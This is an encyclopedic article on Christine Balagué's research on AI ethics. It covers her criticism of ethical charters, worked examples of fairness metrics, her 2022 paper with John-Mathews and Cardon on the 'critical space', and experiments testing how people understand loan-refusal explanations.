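# Christine Balagué's research on ethics in machine learning

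## Balagué's research programme and her criticism of ethical charters

Christine Balagué is a French management scholar who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence, especially the gap between the principles organisations publish and the systems they build. She is Professor of AI and Society at Institut Mines-Télécom Business School and founded the research network Good in Tech. Her co-authors include Dominique Cardon, a sociologist at Sciences Po in Paris, and Jean-Marie John-Mathews, whose doctoral thesis she supervised.

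Machine learning, the technique behind most of the systems she studies, is the branch of AI in which a program works out a rule from examples. To build a program that screens job applicants, for instance, a developer supplies records of past applicants and the outcomes of their applications. The program then searches for the rule that best reproduces those outcomes, so nobody has to specify what makes an applicant promising. If the company used to turn women away, a program applying that rule may well do the same.

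Many organisations have responded to such worries by publishing ethical charters, which list general principles, such as fairness or transparency, that they say their AI will follow. Balagué thinks charters achieve little by themselves, and in her later research she looks for what might achieve more.

### From online marketing to digital policy

Balagué came to ethics from marketing. Her curriculum vitae, *Christine Balague*, lists a master's degree in management from the business school ESSEC (1987), another in econometrics and statistics from ENSAE (1993) and a doctorate in management from HEC Paris (2005). Her conference papers from the 2000s are largely about how advertising spreads online. In 2005 she modelled how a promotional game spreads from one internet user to the next, and a year later she tried to predict which users would pass things on.

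Two research chairs followed, which in this French usage are research programmes lasting a few years with outside partners. The first, on social networks, ran from 2013 to 2015 with a budget of €900,000. The second, which also covered connected objects such as smart watches, ran from 2016 to 2019 with €580,000 and the support of Huawei, the appliance maker SEB and the medical device company Medtronic. The first talk on the ethics of algorithms listed in her CV was in February 2016, after she had spent more than ten years modelling how consumers behave online.

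Her policy work began in the same period. In 2013 she became vice-president of the National Digital Council, whose members the French president appoints to advise the government. Her CV gives both 2015 and 2016 as the end of her term. The council reported in those years on topics including net neutrality, e-health and digital inclusion. From 2015 to 2018 she sat on CERNA, a digital research ethics committee set up by an alliance of French research bodies. A more recent biography on the trade site Risk.net, *Christine Balagué*, lists her as a member of the Defence Ethics Committee and of a commission of the national health authority that studies the impact of its recommendations. She also held a non-resident fellowship at the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy think tank, in 2024.

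### The Good in Tech chair

IMT, the group of schools that includes Balagué's, launched the Good in Tech chair with Sciences Po and the Fondation du Risque, a research foundation, on 12 September 2019. Balagué directed it with Marie-Laure Salles-Djelic, dean of the School of Management and Innovation at Sciences Po. Institut Louis Bachelier's *Good In Tech* lists Balagué and Cardon as the scientific team and 31 March 2025 as the chair's end date.

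The programme had four parts. Researchers were to find measures of responsible digital innovation, develop technology that is responsible "by design", imagine possible digital futures, and compare ways of governing digital innovation and technology at the company, national and European levels. The programme explicitly aimed for a European alternative to the American and Chinese models. To explain the measurement part, Balagué said in *Good in Tech*, an I'MTech interview, that most companies have a policy on corporate social responsibility, but few of the indicators in it concern digital innovation, even though every sector is now developing AI.

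The "by design" part is an example of ethics by design, which means building ethical requirements into a system as engineers design it, instead of judging it afterwards. Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) use the term more narrowly in *From What to How*. They compare ethics by design to a speed bump, which slows down an ambulance as much as any other car. They compare "pro-ethical design" to a speed camera, because a driver in an emergency can still choose to speed and pay the fine. Balagué's usage seems to cover both.

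The chair's first backers were the insurer AG2R La Mondiale, the standards body Afnor, the IT services company CGI, the food company Danone, the consultancy FaberNovel and the asset manager Sycomore. (IMT referred to five companies in its announcement but listed these six. Balagué named five in the interview, leaving out AG2R.) Later partners included CGI and the data consultancy Artefact.

Corporate funding matters here because the chair also studies companies. Balagué told I'MTech that the partners open their data, supply use cases and help researchers understand the economic problems that firms face. An outsider would struggle to get the same access. The risk lies mainly in the choice of questions. According to Institut Louis Bachelier, the work on governance starts from the idea that responsible technology wins more users and so makes markets grow, and Balagué added that companies will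 accept responsibility only if it does not slow innovation. Whether responsible technology is profitable is an empirical question, and sponsors would obviously prefer the answer to be yes. However, the 2022 paper on fairness that she wrote with John-Mathews and Cardon acknowledges the chair's support and still concludes, against any sponsor's likely wishes, that designers can hardly be expected to correct unfair algorithms voluntarily, without a binding mechanism.

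### The articles of 2017 and 2018 and the chapter of 2021

Balagué (2017) put her case to a general audience in *L'éthique, grande oubliée des algorithmes ?* (roughly, "Ethics, the forgotten side of algorithms?"). The bibliographic record lists her as the author, but the English reprint, UP' Magazine's *Ethics, the great oblivion of algorithms?*, reads like a journalist's article that quotes her, so it is safest to attribute only the quoted remarks to her.

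The main criticism in the article is of opacity. Two people who type the same query into Google get different results, and the ranking uses more than a hundred parameters about the user, but Google treats their exact nature as a trade secret. The other theme is that developers' values end up in the code. Balagué says data scientists try to optimise their algorithms without necessarily thinking about the ethics of the resulting choices. Grazia Cecere, an economist at the same school, gives the example of a large social network that showed an advertisement for science and technology mostly to men, although women had shown more interest in the subject.

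The article's clearest example is medical imaging, where an algorithm that misses fewer ill people (false negatives) will wrongly flag more healthy people as ill (false positives). Doctors prefer false positives, while the scientists who develop the algorithm, according to the article, lean towards false negatives. More data will not settle which of them is right, so someone has to decide how many false positives to accept.

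Transparency was a popular remedy at the time, and a French law of October 2016 had imposed it on public algorithms. Balagué supported it and sat on the scientific board of TransAlgo, a platform for measuring how transparent an algorithm is, but she thought current efforts did not go far enough. She pointed out that Twitter had begun to show users the interests it ascribed to them but did not explain how it had arrived at those interests. She also called for ethnographic research on developers, in which social scientists would spend time among the people who write the code and study their intentions. This proposal was already close to the programme she set out later.

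Many of her talks in these years were about health, including *L'éthique des algorithmes en santé* (Balagué, 2017), which she gave at a workshop in Toulouse. A year later, in *Développer des algorithmes responsables* (Balagué, 2018), she weighed the gains from machine learning in early diagnosis, cancer care, genome sequencing and imaging against its possible effects on patients and society. *Intelligence artificielle vers la transparence des algorithmes*, an article in Le Quotidien du Médecin that gives her first name as Catherine, reports that she was also considering an agency to rate companies.

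By 2021, Balagué was writing for managers. *The challenge of responsible AI* (Balagué, 2021) reviews the harms of AI, the concept of ethics and existing initiatives, examines products shown at the 2020 CES technology fair in Las Vegas, and ends with guidelines for managers and metrics for corporate social responsibility. Balagué deposited the record of the chapter in August 2020, before the European Commission proposed its AI law. This timing may partly explain why the chapter leaves so much of the work to firms.

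### Three phases, 84 charters and four objections

Balagué later divided the field into three phases in *De l’éthique de l’IA à la future régulation de l’IA act*, a set of undated slides that cite the 2022 paper. In the first phase, AI ethics consists of general principles. In the second, computer scientists respond with technical corrections for unfairness and for algorithms that nobody can explain. In the third, computer scientists and social scientists rethink the design of AI together. She places her own paper with John-Mathews and Cardon in this phase.

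This sequence is a bit too neat as a chronology, because computer scientists were publishing methods to counter discriminatory algorithms by 2010, before most charters were written. It works better as an order of argument, in which each phase is meant to address what the previous one left undone.

The literature often puts the number of charters at 84. The 2022 paper attributes this figure to a 2016 article by the Oxford scholar Brent Mittelstadt and others, but it comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who searched for documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI. They found 84, of which 88% had appeared after 2016, so the 2016 article could not have counted them. Private companies had issued 19 of the documents and government agencies 18. Three came from France, including one from CERNA, the committee that Balagué sat on.

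Transparency occurs in 73 of the documents, justice and fairness in 68, and solidarity in only 6. No principle occurs in all of them. The same term often covers different demands in different documents. Under transparency, some call for developers to disclose source code, others the limitations of the system, and others how much money went into it.

Balagué lists four objections to this kind of ethics, each in one line. Principles are hard to apply, they don't account for the particular model, they leave out the context in which people develop it, and too many top-down measures have side effects. Much of the reasoning is in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019), which she cites and which compares AI with medicine.

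Mittelstadt observes that medicine also relies on a few broad principles, but it has ethics committees, licensing boards and a long record of precedents that turn them into rules for particular cases. AI has no proven method for turning principles into such rules. "Fairness" is an essentially contested concept, so people can sincerely and rationally mean different things by it, and the differences become apparent only when someone has to build something. Morley and colleagues cite a survey in which 79% of tech workers said they would like practical resources for ethical questions.

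Credit scoring illustrates the complaint about particular models. A bank clerk could check a simple formula with twenty variables by hand, but nobody can do that with a neural network that takes in thousands. A bank that promises transparency therefore commits itself to quite different things in the two cases.

A list of values does not change the conditions in which AI developers work. Mittelstadt stresses that a doctor and a patient want roughly the same thing, whereas an AI developer works under pressure to cut costs for a company with duties to its shareholders, often on a system that no single person fully understands.

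The objection about side effects is the least developed of the four, because Balagué does not name the effects. One possible effect is that companies' declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate, as Mittelstadt warns. Another appears in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019), in which Greene, Hoffmann and Stark analysed seven prominent value statements. They found that the statements adopt the language of some critics but leave ethics to technical experts, with little sense that anyone might limit the technology. But these are mostly effects of voluntary promises, so they are weaker evidence about rules imposed from above.

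### The case for keeping a charter

The criticism is now largely accepted. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) reports that many AI ethicists now regard a focus on high-level principles as insufficient at best, though some work on principles continues. Still, a good reply to the criticism draws on the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

Floridi worries about what he calls ethics shopping. In his definition, quoted by Morley and colleagues, an organisation picks and mixes available principles to justify what it was already doing, instead of measuring its conduct against a public standard. The large number of charters makes this easy. But an ethics with no fixed principles, in which people work out the norms afresh in each situation, could make it even easier, because a company could defend nearly any practice as right for its circumstances.

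Balagué and her co-authors argue for norms that emerge from particular situations, but in the 2022 paper they grant that this approach may be too flexible and say that companies need a clear process of review and evaluation based on a charter of principles. This puts them closer to the defenders of charters than the four objections suggest. It also fits the medical comparison, because medicine kept its principles and built institutions around them. The objections hold against a charter that stands alone, but they are much weaker against one that a review board has the power to enforce.

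### Five measures of fairness

A board whose charter includes the word "fairness" still has to decide what to measure. Fair ML is the branch of machine learning that defines fairness as a measurable quantity and adjusts data, training or decisions to improve it. It offers several fairness metrics, which are numbers that compare how an algorithm treats two groups. Balagué defines five of them in her slides, and an invented case shows how much they differ. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and that an algorithm decides as follows.

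| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would succeed in the job | 50 | 30 |
| Of these, accepted | 40 | 24 |
| Would not succeed | 50 | 70 |
| Of these, accepted | 10 | 14 |
| Accepted in total | 50 | 38 |

The true positive rate is the share of suitable applicants the algorithm accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it accepts.

| Metric | Requirement | Men | Women | Result |
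|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Equal acceptance rates | 50% | 38% | Fails |
| Disparate impact | Ratio of acceptance rates close to 1 | 50% | 38% | Fails (0.76) |
| Equal opportunity | Equal true positive rates | 80% | 80% | Holds |
| Equalized odds | Equal true and false positive rates | 80% and 20% | 80% and 20% | Holds |
| Predictive parity | Equal share of accepted applicants who would succeed | 80% | 63% | Fails |

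So a suitable woman has the same chance of being hired as a suitable man, but women get fewer of the jobs. An employer who looks only at the people hired will also find that the women do worse, even though the algorithm's error rates are the same for both groups.

The cause is that 50% of the men would succeed but only 30% of the women. If *p* is the share of a group who would succeed, *t* the true positive rate and *f* the false positive rate, the algorithm accepts a share *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*) of the group, and a share *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) of those accepted would succeed. If *t* and *f* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the acceptance rates must differ too, unless *t* equals *f* and the algorithm is no better than a lottery. Predictive parity must also fail, unless the algorithm accepts no unsuitable applicants or no suitable ones.

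The board also cannot correct one number and keep the rest. To reach statistical parity without accepting fewer men, the algorithm would have to accept 12 more women, and only 6 suitable ones are left. Even if it found all 6, the true positive rate for women would rise to 100% and the false positive rate to 29%, so equal opportunity and equalized odds would both fail. The share of accepted women who would succeed would also drop from 63% to 60%. A real employer also never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

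## The 2022 paper on fairness: social categories, behavioural data and a procedure for criticism

Any fairness metric requires people to be sorted into groups first, such as men and women. In a theoretical paper, *From Reality to World. A Critical Perspective on AI Fairness*, John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué (2022) ask what happens when the data no longer contain such groups. They argue that designers answer complaints about crude categories by giving algorithms ever more detailed records of behaviour, and that this makes the algorithms harder to criticise. They propose a procedure for examining such algorithms. Their earlier paper on the subject, *How Big Data modifies tools for responsible AI?*, presented at the International Conference on Information Systems (ICIS) in 2019, offered a framework for comparing ways of building ethics into AI.

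### Three spaces and two loan datasets

The French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot use the term "reality test" for an occasion, such as a hiring process or an exam, in which people are evaluated and ranked. John-Mathews, Cardon and Balagué treat a selection algorithm as a reality test and divide it into three "spaces".

In recruitment, the observed space is what the employer has on file, such as gender, qualifications and past jobs. The decision space contains the results, for instance a score for each applicant. Between them lies the hypothesis space, which contains the qualities the employer really wants, like motivation or competence. No file records these directly, so the designer has to find stand-ins for them in the observed space. (Machine learning textbooks usually mean something else by "hypothesis space", namely the set of rules a program can choose from.)

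The hypothesis space matters because it gives critics claims to dispute. If a degree is supposed to stand for competence, people can ask whether it does, and whether it does so equally well for men and women. A data scientist can check whether equally competent black and white applicants get different decisions.

The paper compares two loan datasets to show how this becomes harder. The German credit dataset, published in 1990, describes 1,000 past applicants with 20 variables and labels 700 of them good risks and 300 bad. Most variables have only a few possible values, such as the five for employment, which range from unemployed to highly qualified. The other dataset comes from Lu, Zhang and Li's study of lending in China, which won the best paper award at ICIS in 2019. For each applicant it includes online purchases (down to the time of the order and who received the goods), calls, use of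 phone apps, GPS movements and social media posts with the number of likes. It is much harder to say what the time of an online order stands for than to guess why employment might matter for repaying a loan, and a model may take in tens of thousands of such details.

The terms for this contrast come from Boltanski's book *On Critique*. He calls the social order fixed by institutions and their categories "reality", and everything that happens "world". The German dataset describes people using the categories of reality, whereas lenders who use the Chinese one hope to capture more of the world. Criticism takes two corresponding forms. A "realist" critic accepts the usual categories and complains about how a test treats them, as when an exam favours children from privileged families. Most complaints about algorithms are of this kind, including the best-known one about recruitment, which concerns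 a hiring algorithm Amazon had in 2015. It learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked women down. A "radical" critic says that the categories themselves are arbitrary and miss what is particular about each candidate.

### Corrections that keep the categories

Fair ML responds to realist criticism by having the designer pick a metric and then intervene at one of three points. Before training, the designer can change the data, for instance by giving more weight to the records of women whom the company hired. During training, the designer can restrict the program to rules with, say, similar true positive rates for both sexes. After training, the designer can change the decisions, perhaps by lowering the score that women need. IBM's free toolkit AI Fairness 360 supports all three interventions and, according to the statistician Gilbert Saporta in *Fairness, explainability, paradoxes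 and bias* (2022), includes 71 measures of fairness.

John-Mathews and colleagues think these corrections fall short for several reasons, one of which is that bias begins in society. Their example is a mostly male team of data scientists trying to make a hiring algorithm fairer to women. This example is weak because it shows a problem with the team but doesn't show whether the algorithm is worse as a result. Saporta's example is better. If women have less access to training, they will have less chance of getting senior jobs, and a hiring quota does nothing about the cause.

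They also object that the categories are too crude. In *The displacement of reality tests*, a companion article written without Balagué, Cardon and John-Mathews (2023) give an example from Cardon's university, Sciences Po. To admit more students from poorer families, it created a separate admissions route for pupils at secondary schools in disadvantaged areas. Sciences Po used the school as a proxy for the parents' social position, so middle-class pupils at the same schools could take places intended for poorer pupils.

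Another objection is that fairness measures can reduce performance. An employer who removes applicants' addresses may reduce racial discrimination, because address and race are correlated, but addresses may also correlate with skills, so the predictions may get worse. This loss is not inevitable. In aivancity's *FAIR AI*, the programme of a French workshop on fairness, the researcher Patrick Loiseau describes a model in which an employer's estimates of quality are less precise for one group than for another. Less precise estimates are more often far too high, so a selective employer who simply takes the highest scores will hire too many overrated candidates from that group. If the employer does not know about the difference in precision, a rule that limits the gap in acceptance rates improves the quality of the people hired under certain conditions. The rule lowers quality, though only to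 a limited extent, when the employer already allows for the difference.

### Inequality within groups

One objection is that a correction can make two groups more equal while making the members of one group less equal to each other. In the invented case of 100 men and 100 women, the algorithm accepted 50 men and 38 women. Suppose 40 of the women are affluent and 60 are poorer, and the employer wants to accept 12 more women to reach statistical parity.

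| | Affluent women (40) | Poorer women (60) | All women (100) | Gap among women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 20 accepted (50%) | 18 accepted (30%) | 38% | 20 points |
| 12 more affluent women | 32 accepted (80%) | 18 accepted (30%) | 50% | 50 points |
| 12 more poorer women | 20 accepted (50%) | 30 accepted (50%) | 50% | 0 points |

Both corrections achieve statistical parity between women and men. One more than doubles the gap between affluent and poorer women, and the other closes it completely, but anyone who looks only at parity will think them equally good. So the objection shows that corrections can worsen inequality within groups unnoticed, not that they always worsen it. The risk is considerable in practice, because an employer who needs 12 more women will probably take those with the next-highest scores, and if things like unpaid internships raise the scores, most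 of these women will be affluent.

Income could be added to the categories, and then perhaps age, disability and region, but the number of groups grows very quickly with each addition. Ten characteristics with two values each give 1,024 possible groups, five times the number of applicants in the example. Most groups would be empty, and many of the rest would contain one person. If the categories are always too coarse, it may seem better to drop them and collect as much as possible about each individual.

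### Replacing categories with behaviour

John-Mathews and colleagues call this the "radical response". Lu and colleagues found that adding data on applicants' phone use and movements to a credit model made it fairer to those with lower incomes and less education, without needing a theory of why people default. Cai and colleagues argued in 2020 that gaps between groups arise because decision-makers have better information about some groups than others. They recommended collecting more information about candidates close to the borderline, where it could change the outcome. In recruitment, some systems analyse how candidates react in video interviews, or what they buy.

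Such data need different methods of calculation. A neural network compresses them into a smaller set of numbers in its inner layers, and some of these may correspond to traits that nobody defined in advance, such as a tendency to smile. The authors call these inner layers the "statistical space". Some researchers try to make this space fair by design. One method trains two networks against each other. The first compresses the data and predicts, for example, who will repay a loan, while the second predicts the applicant's sex from the compressed data. Training succeeds when the first network predicts repayment well and the second cannot reliably identify the applicant's sex.

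This concern comes from Boltanski's theory of domination. Under what he calls simple domination, the people in charge of a test defend it by correcting the faults that critics point out, while under complex domination they keep changing the test itself. For example, if a candidate complains that her degree is a crude measure of her ability, they assess her with an algorithm that uses thousands of measures, none of which she would recognise as a description of herself. Only experts can work with such data, and they now justify the result by claiming that the data capture the world as it is, instead of appealing to a principle that others could dispute, such as merit.

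To show that ordinary people already struggle to argue with algorithms, the authors cite a 2020 study by Saha and colleagues, which found that people had trouble understanding statistical parity and that those who agreed with it tended not to understand it. But statistical parity is about the simplest metric in Fair ML, so this finding counts at least as much against the realist approach.

Cardon and John-Mathews set the argument in a longer history. Sciences Po's médialab had already listed their article in June 2021, so the two papers were probably developed in parallel. They distinguish four kinds of test. In a performance test, such as an anonymous exam, only what candidates do on the day counts. A form test applies a fixed rule to a few criteria, for example by giving single mothers priority for a childcare place. A file test combines a dossier with an interview, as in most recruitment.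 A continuous test relies on traces of everyday behaviour. Institutions adopt new kinds of test partly in response to criticism of the old ones, but the continuous test is unusually hard to criticise. Critics can show that an exam is unfair by comparing the pass rate of working-class pupils with that of everyone else, whereas GPS traces don't belong to any such group, so critics have nothing to compare them with.

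They also make two concessions that weaken the 2022 argument. First, continuous tests are common in targeted advertising and online recommendations, but in 2023 they had not yet spread far into recruitment, medicine or education, so part of the shift was still a forecast. Second, the data these systems collect are only fragments of behaviour, far from the world in Boltanski's sense. They expect criticism to survive because people will still notice the difference between the data and the world.

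The distinction between the realist and radical responses is also less clear than the 2022 paper suggests. It cites the same method, published by Zemel and colleagues in 2013, both as a realist correction of the training data and as an example of the radical response. The method with two competing networks is similarly ambiguous, since training a network to guess an applicant's sex requires data that record it. Lu and colleagues judged fairness by income and education, both very conventional categories. In these cases the researchers still rely on categories, but they use them to train or check the model, not to describe each applicant to it.

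### The four steps of the critical space

John-Mathews and colleagues propose a "critical space", a procedure in which designers, users and others probe an algorithm and debate the categories that emerge. They do not want to return to a few fixed categories. They illustrate the procedure with a company that has video interviews and purchase records for its applicants and wants to predict who will get the best evaluations two years after being hired.

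The participants start by breaking down the objective, asking what a good employee is and who gets to define it. Hard work, pleasantness and competence are different qualities, and each suggests something different to look for in the algorithm.

Next they experiment. They might alter an applicant's purchases, keep everything else the same and see whether the decision changes. They can learn little about a large neural network from a single experiment, but they get some idea of how it behaves around that one case.

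The third step is to repeat such experiments until stable patterns appear. In the example, the participants notice that the algorithm selects too many candidates who smile in the interview and later disappoint. They then find that smiling candidates who also buy on impulse turn out to be bad employees. These candidates form a new category that no institution had defined.

Finally, the participants debate whether a company may use this category to decide whom it hires. They may include end users, data scientists, product managers, and external auditors or an ethics committee. To learn who the people in the category are, the company can survey individuals in its training data and ask for conventional details such as age and sex.

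The experiments are not enough for the third step. Changing an applicant's purchases shows how the algorithm's output changes, but not how such a person would do at work. For that the company needs performance records, which it has only for the people it hired. Saporta is more pessimistic and says that whether a recruit does the job well is almost never observable. Even where a company keeps two-year evaluations, they record the opinion of a manager, who may also be prejudiced.

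Some of the patterns found may also be due to chance. With 50 recorded traits there are 1,225 possible pairs, and an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would flag about 61 of them even if none were related to performance. The usual safeguard is to check a suspected pattern on new data, which the paper's four steps do not include.

### Whether opacity prevents criticism

The authors say that there is "no chance" of guaranteeing fairness in the realist sense unless somebody can interpret the network's inner representation. This is too strong, because an auditor can work out the acceptance rates of men and women from a list of decisions and each applicant's sex, without knowing anything about the model. If the employer keeps performance records, the auditor can also compare how the accepted men and women did. Saporta makes the general point that transparency is a property of the algorithm,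 while fairness concerns how its use affects different groups. Cardon and John-Mathews acknowledge in a footnote that some Fair ML researchers now test for bias after the event, which in effect turns the machine's test back into a form test.

The auditor needs to know who belongs to which group, and this can be a serious obstacle. According to aivancity's workshop programme, French rules generally forbid collecting ethnic data, although such data are essential for reducing discrimination by origin. The fourth step of the critical space depends on the same information, because its surveys are meant to recover the categories that the behavioural data lack. So a French company that followed the procedure faithfully might still be unable to tell whether its new category mostly contains people of one origin.

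Opacity does more harm when an individual wants to contest a decision or when an audit overlooks a group. A rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot calculate any rates from it, so the authors are right that she would struggle to contest it. An audit covers only the groups that somebody thought to check, so it would miss an unexpected group such as impulse buyers who smile. The best argument for the critical space is probably that its experiments could find such groups.

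It is less clear what should happen once the participants have found one. The authors set conditions for the process, mainly that it should be open to as many people as possible, but they explicitly decline to say what makes a category acceptable. If the survey shows that smiling impulse buyers are mostly young women, the participants can appeal to the familiar idea of discrimination by age and sex. But if the category does not overlap with any protected group, some participants may say that an applicant's shopping is none of the employer's business, and others that anything that predicts performance is fair. The paper has no rule for settling this disagreement, and it does not give the participants the power to stop the company from using the algorithm.

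The authors call their approach "mainly speculative". It assumes that researchers will develop adequate tools for exploring neural networks. In 2022, their attempt at a critical space, the AI Autopsy Platform, was still under construction.

### Reception

The paper does not seem to have started much of a debate, and direct criticism of it is hard to find. IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists a 2023 article by Manis and Madhavaram about AI in marketing among the works that cite it.

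John-Mathews and Cardon, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, have engaged most fully with its argument. Besides *The displacement of reality tests*, they wrote an essay on the crisis of social categories (John-Mathews and Cardon, 2022) that again describes AI models as an attempt to overcome criticism of rigid categories. They also presented the 2022 argument at the French workshop, whose other speakers included computer scientists, lawyers and an economist.

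Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous" relationship with what happens to people, and that critics should examine the organisations and politics around it. Though not a reply to the 2022 paper, this argument challenges the critical space as well as Fair ML, because participants who spend their time probing a hiring algorithm may never ask why the company has so few jobs to offer or whether it should use an algorithm at all.

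Westerstrand (2025), in *Fairness in AI systems development*, looks for the kind of standard that the critical space lacks. Westerstrand argues that complying with the European Union's AI Act does not settle ethical questions such as which fairness metric to choose, and turns to the philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice. Rawls ranks basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, and then the requirement that inequalities benefit the least advantaged. These principles would probably favour the poorer women for the 12 extra places. They help less with the smiling impulse buyers, because the participants would first have to agree whether an employer who studies people's shopping is interfering with a basic liberty.

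## Experiments on explanations of algorithmic decisions

Jean-Marie John-Mathews tested whether rejected applicants find it easier to contest a company's decision when the company explains it. He did so in two papers he wrote alone during the doctorate Balagué supervised. His thesis includes the arguments of both, according to Institut Louis Bachelier's *D. thesis defense of Jean-Marie John-Mathews*. Balagué cites the first paper in her slides, which place explanations in the second phase of AI ethics, that of technical responses.

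### One refused loan, explained three ways

A bank that wants to explain its decisions can use a model simple enough for people to read directly, or it can keep a complex model and explain its decisions after they are made, which is called post-hoc explanation. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) describes these as the two dominant approaches in machine learning and notes growing scepticism about the second.

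*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compares them using an applicant from the German credit dataset. Its readable model is a points system in which the bank accepts anyone with more than 210 points.

| | Applicant | Points | A better-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | €1,500 | 43 | €3,000–4,000 (52) |
| Duration | 26 months | 9 | 6–12 months (19) |
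| Instalments, as share of income | 4% | 36 | 3% (39) |
| Time in employment | 5 years | 42 | None |
| Property | Car | 38 | Real estate (48) |
| Earlier loans from the bank | One | 33 | More than two (37) |
| Total | | 201 | |

The applicant can see that either repaying within 6 to 12 months or owning a house would have brought her score to 211 points. She can also see that, oddly, she would have scored higher if she had asked for more money.

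The complex model is a small neural network trained on the same data. Shapley values are one way to explain its decision. They measure how much each variable raised or lowered the result. The method adds the variables one at a time, in every possible order (720 orders for six variables), and averages the change that each one makes. In a points system, a variable's Shapley value would be the applicant's points for that variable minus the average applicant's points for it. So a chart of Shapley values can show the applicant whether her car helped, but not that a house would have earned ten points more.

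The other post-hoc explanation is a counterfactual, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Here the network would have accepted her if she had asked for between €3,000 and €4,000, or for a term of less than 12 months.

### What 400 people understood

John-Mathews asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. They formed four groups of 100, each representative of the population by gender and age. One group got no explanation, and the other three each got one type of explanation.

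Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, whether they understood the algorithm, could change their application to get the loan, and could predict the result of another application. Then they answered two test questions on each point, such as whether a term of 8 or 40 months would improve their chances. An asterisk marks a significant difference (at the 5% level) from the group that received no explanation.

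| | No explanation | Points table | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, claimed (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90* | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Understanding, tested (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36* | 1.52* | 1.16 |
| Changing the result, claimed | 3.97 | 4.84* | 4.46* | 4.86* |
| Changing the result, tested | 0.49 | 1.36* | 0.55 | 1.05* |
| Predicting other cases, claimed | 3.93 | 5.02* | 4.31* | 4.36* |
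| Predicting other cases, tested | 0.78 | 1.22* | 0.80 | 0.56* |

People who saw the Shapley chart felt better able to change the result but did about as badly as people who saw no explanation. Those who read the counterfactuals felt better able to predict other cases but did worse. John-Mathews concludes that post-hoc explanations give partial and biased information, that people overestimate what they learn from them, and that companies could use them to divert attention. He recommends simple models wherever possible.

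The test scores depend heavily on what each explanation contained. The points table has the answers to all six questions or strong hints at them. The Shapley chart uses colour to show whether each variable helped or hurt, which is what the understanding test asked, and its readers scored highest on that test. This makes the result less surprising, but it doesn't defend post-hoc explanations, since John-Mathews criticises them for leaving things out. It is more surprising that readers of the counterfactuals averaged only 1.05 out of 2 on the questions about changing the application, because the counterfactuals state both answers.

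The most solid finding is that the Shapley group was overconfident. The drop in prediction among counterfactual readers is less certain, because the study makes 18 comparisons with the group given no explanation, and about one would be significant by chance alone. The experiment involved no attempts at manipulation, so the warning about diverted attention is an inference from that drop.

The recommendation also depends on the case. With six variables, the readable model predicted about as well as the network, so the bank would lose little accuracy by using it. John-Mathews accepts that a readable model is not always possible, for example in image recognition.

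### The four criteria

Balagué takes four criteria for a good explanation from this paper. Comprehensibility means users understand why the algorithm gave them this result. Actionability means they can change the result through their own actions, and generalizability means they can apply what they have learned to other cases. The fourth criterion is complexity, because too much information limits understanding.

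The first three match what John-Mathews tested. He also asked participants about complexity, but the paper gives no results for it. The limited evidence leans slightly the other way, since the points table has 28 entries and the counterfactuals only two sentences, yet the table's readers did better on every test. This presumably wouldn't hold for a table with thousands of entries.

An explanation could meet all four criteria and still leave the reader unaware that the bank had discriminated against her.

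### Denunciatory power

In *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (2021, published in a journal in 2022), John-Mathews adds the missing criterion, denunciatory power, which is how far an explanation lets its reader see and object to an unfair decision.

He worries about how developers choose explanations. Increasingly, they test several on users and keep the one that scores best on measures such as trust or satisfaction. Because complaints are bad for business, a company that chooses this way will tend to keep the explanation that provokes the fewest. That explanation may be the one that best hides unfairness, even if nobody at the company intends this.

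To test this, he ran an experiment in June 2020 with 800 people from a panel run by the market research firm Kantar. (The first paper announces a follow-up with 400 more people and a sexist decision, so the two studies probably share half their participants.) He found a woman in the German data whom the algorithm refused but would have accepted if she had been a man, and asked everyone to imagine having her characteristics. The algorithm used gender for only half of them, and their list of inputs included "Gender: Female". Each half contained the same four groups as before.

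He measured perceived fairness, trust, the wish to contest the decision and the share of people who wrote a negative comment. An explanation has denunciatory power if people react worse to the sexist version than to the other.

| | Fairness, sexist version | Fairness, other version | Negative comments, sexist version | Negative comments, other version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.48 | Not given | 55% | Not given |
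| Points table | 3.4 | 3.7 | 51% | 35% |
| Shapley values | 3.3 | 3.7 | 55% | 44% |
| Counterfactuals | 3.5 | 3.5 | 38% | 39% |

John-Mathews says only the Shapley values had significant denunciatory power, because they lowered both fairness and trust. But in his own tests, the points table significantly increased negative comments. He reports no significant difference between the two versions on any measure for the counterfactuals. Counterfactuals were also the only explanation that significantly reduced criticism of the sexist decision, from 55% without an explanation to 38%, so a company that wanted fewer complaints would choose them.

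The study's design contributed a lot to this result. The counterfactuals had the same wording in both versions because they covered only things an applicant can change, which excluded gender. Most readers would have noticed the discrimination if they had seen a counterfactual such as "If you had been a man, the bank would have accepted you."

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes recourse, which helps people get a better decision next time, from contestability, which gives them grounds to demand that the decision-maker revoke the last one. John-Mathews gave his participants explanations made for recourse and measured whether those explanations helped with something closer to contestability.

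The points table has a more basic problem. In the sexist version, men get 39 points for gender and women 37, but the calculation printed below the table in the appendix comes from the other version, which leaves gender out and totals 201. Two extra points would not have raised that total to the 210 needed for the loan. A participant who added up all seven scores would have reached 243, which is enough. If participants saw the table in this form, the experiment was not a fair test of readable models.

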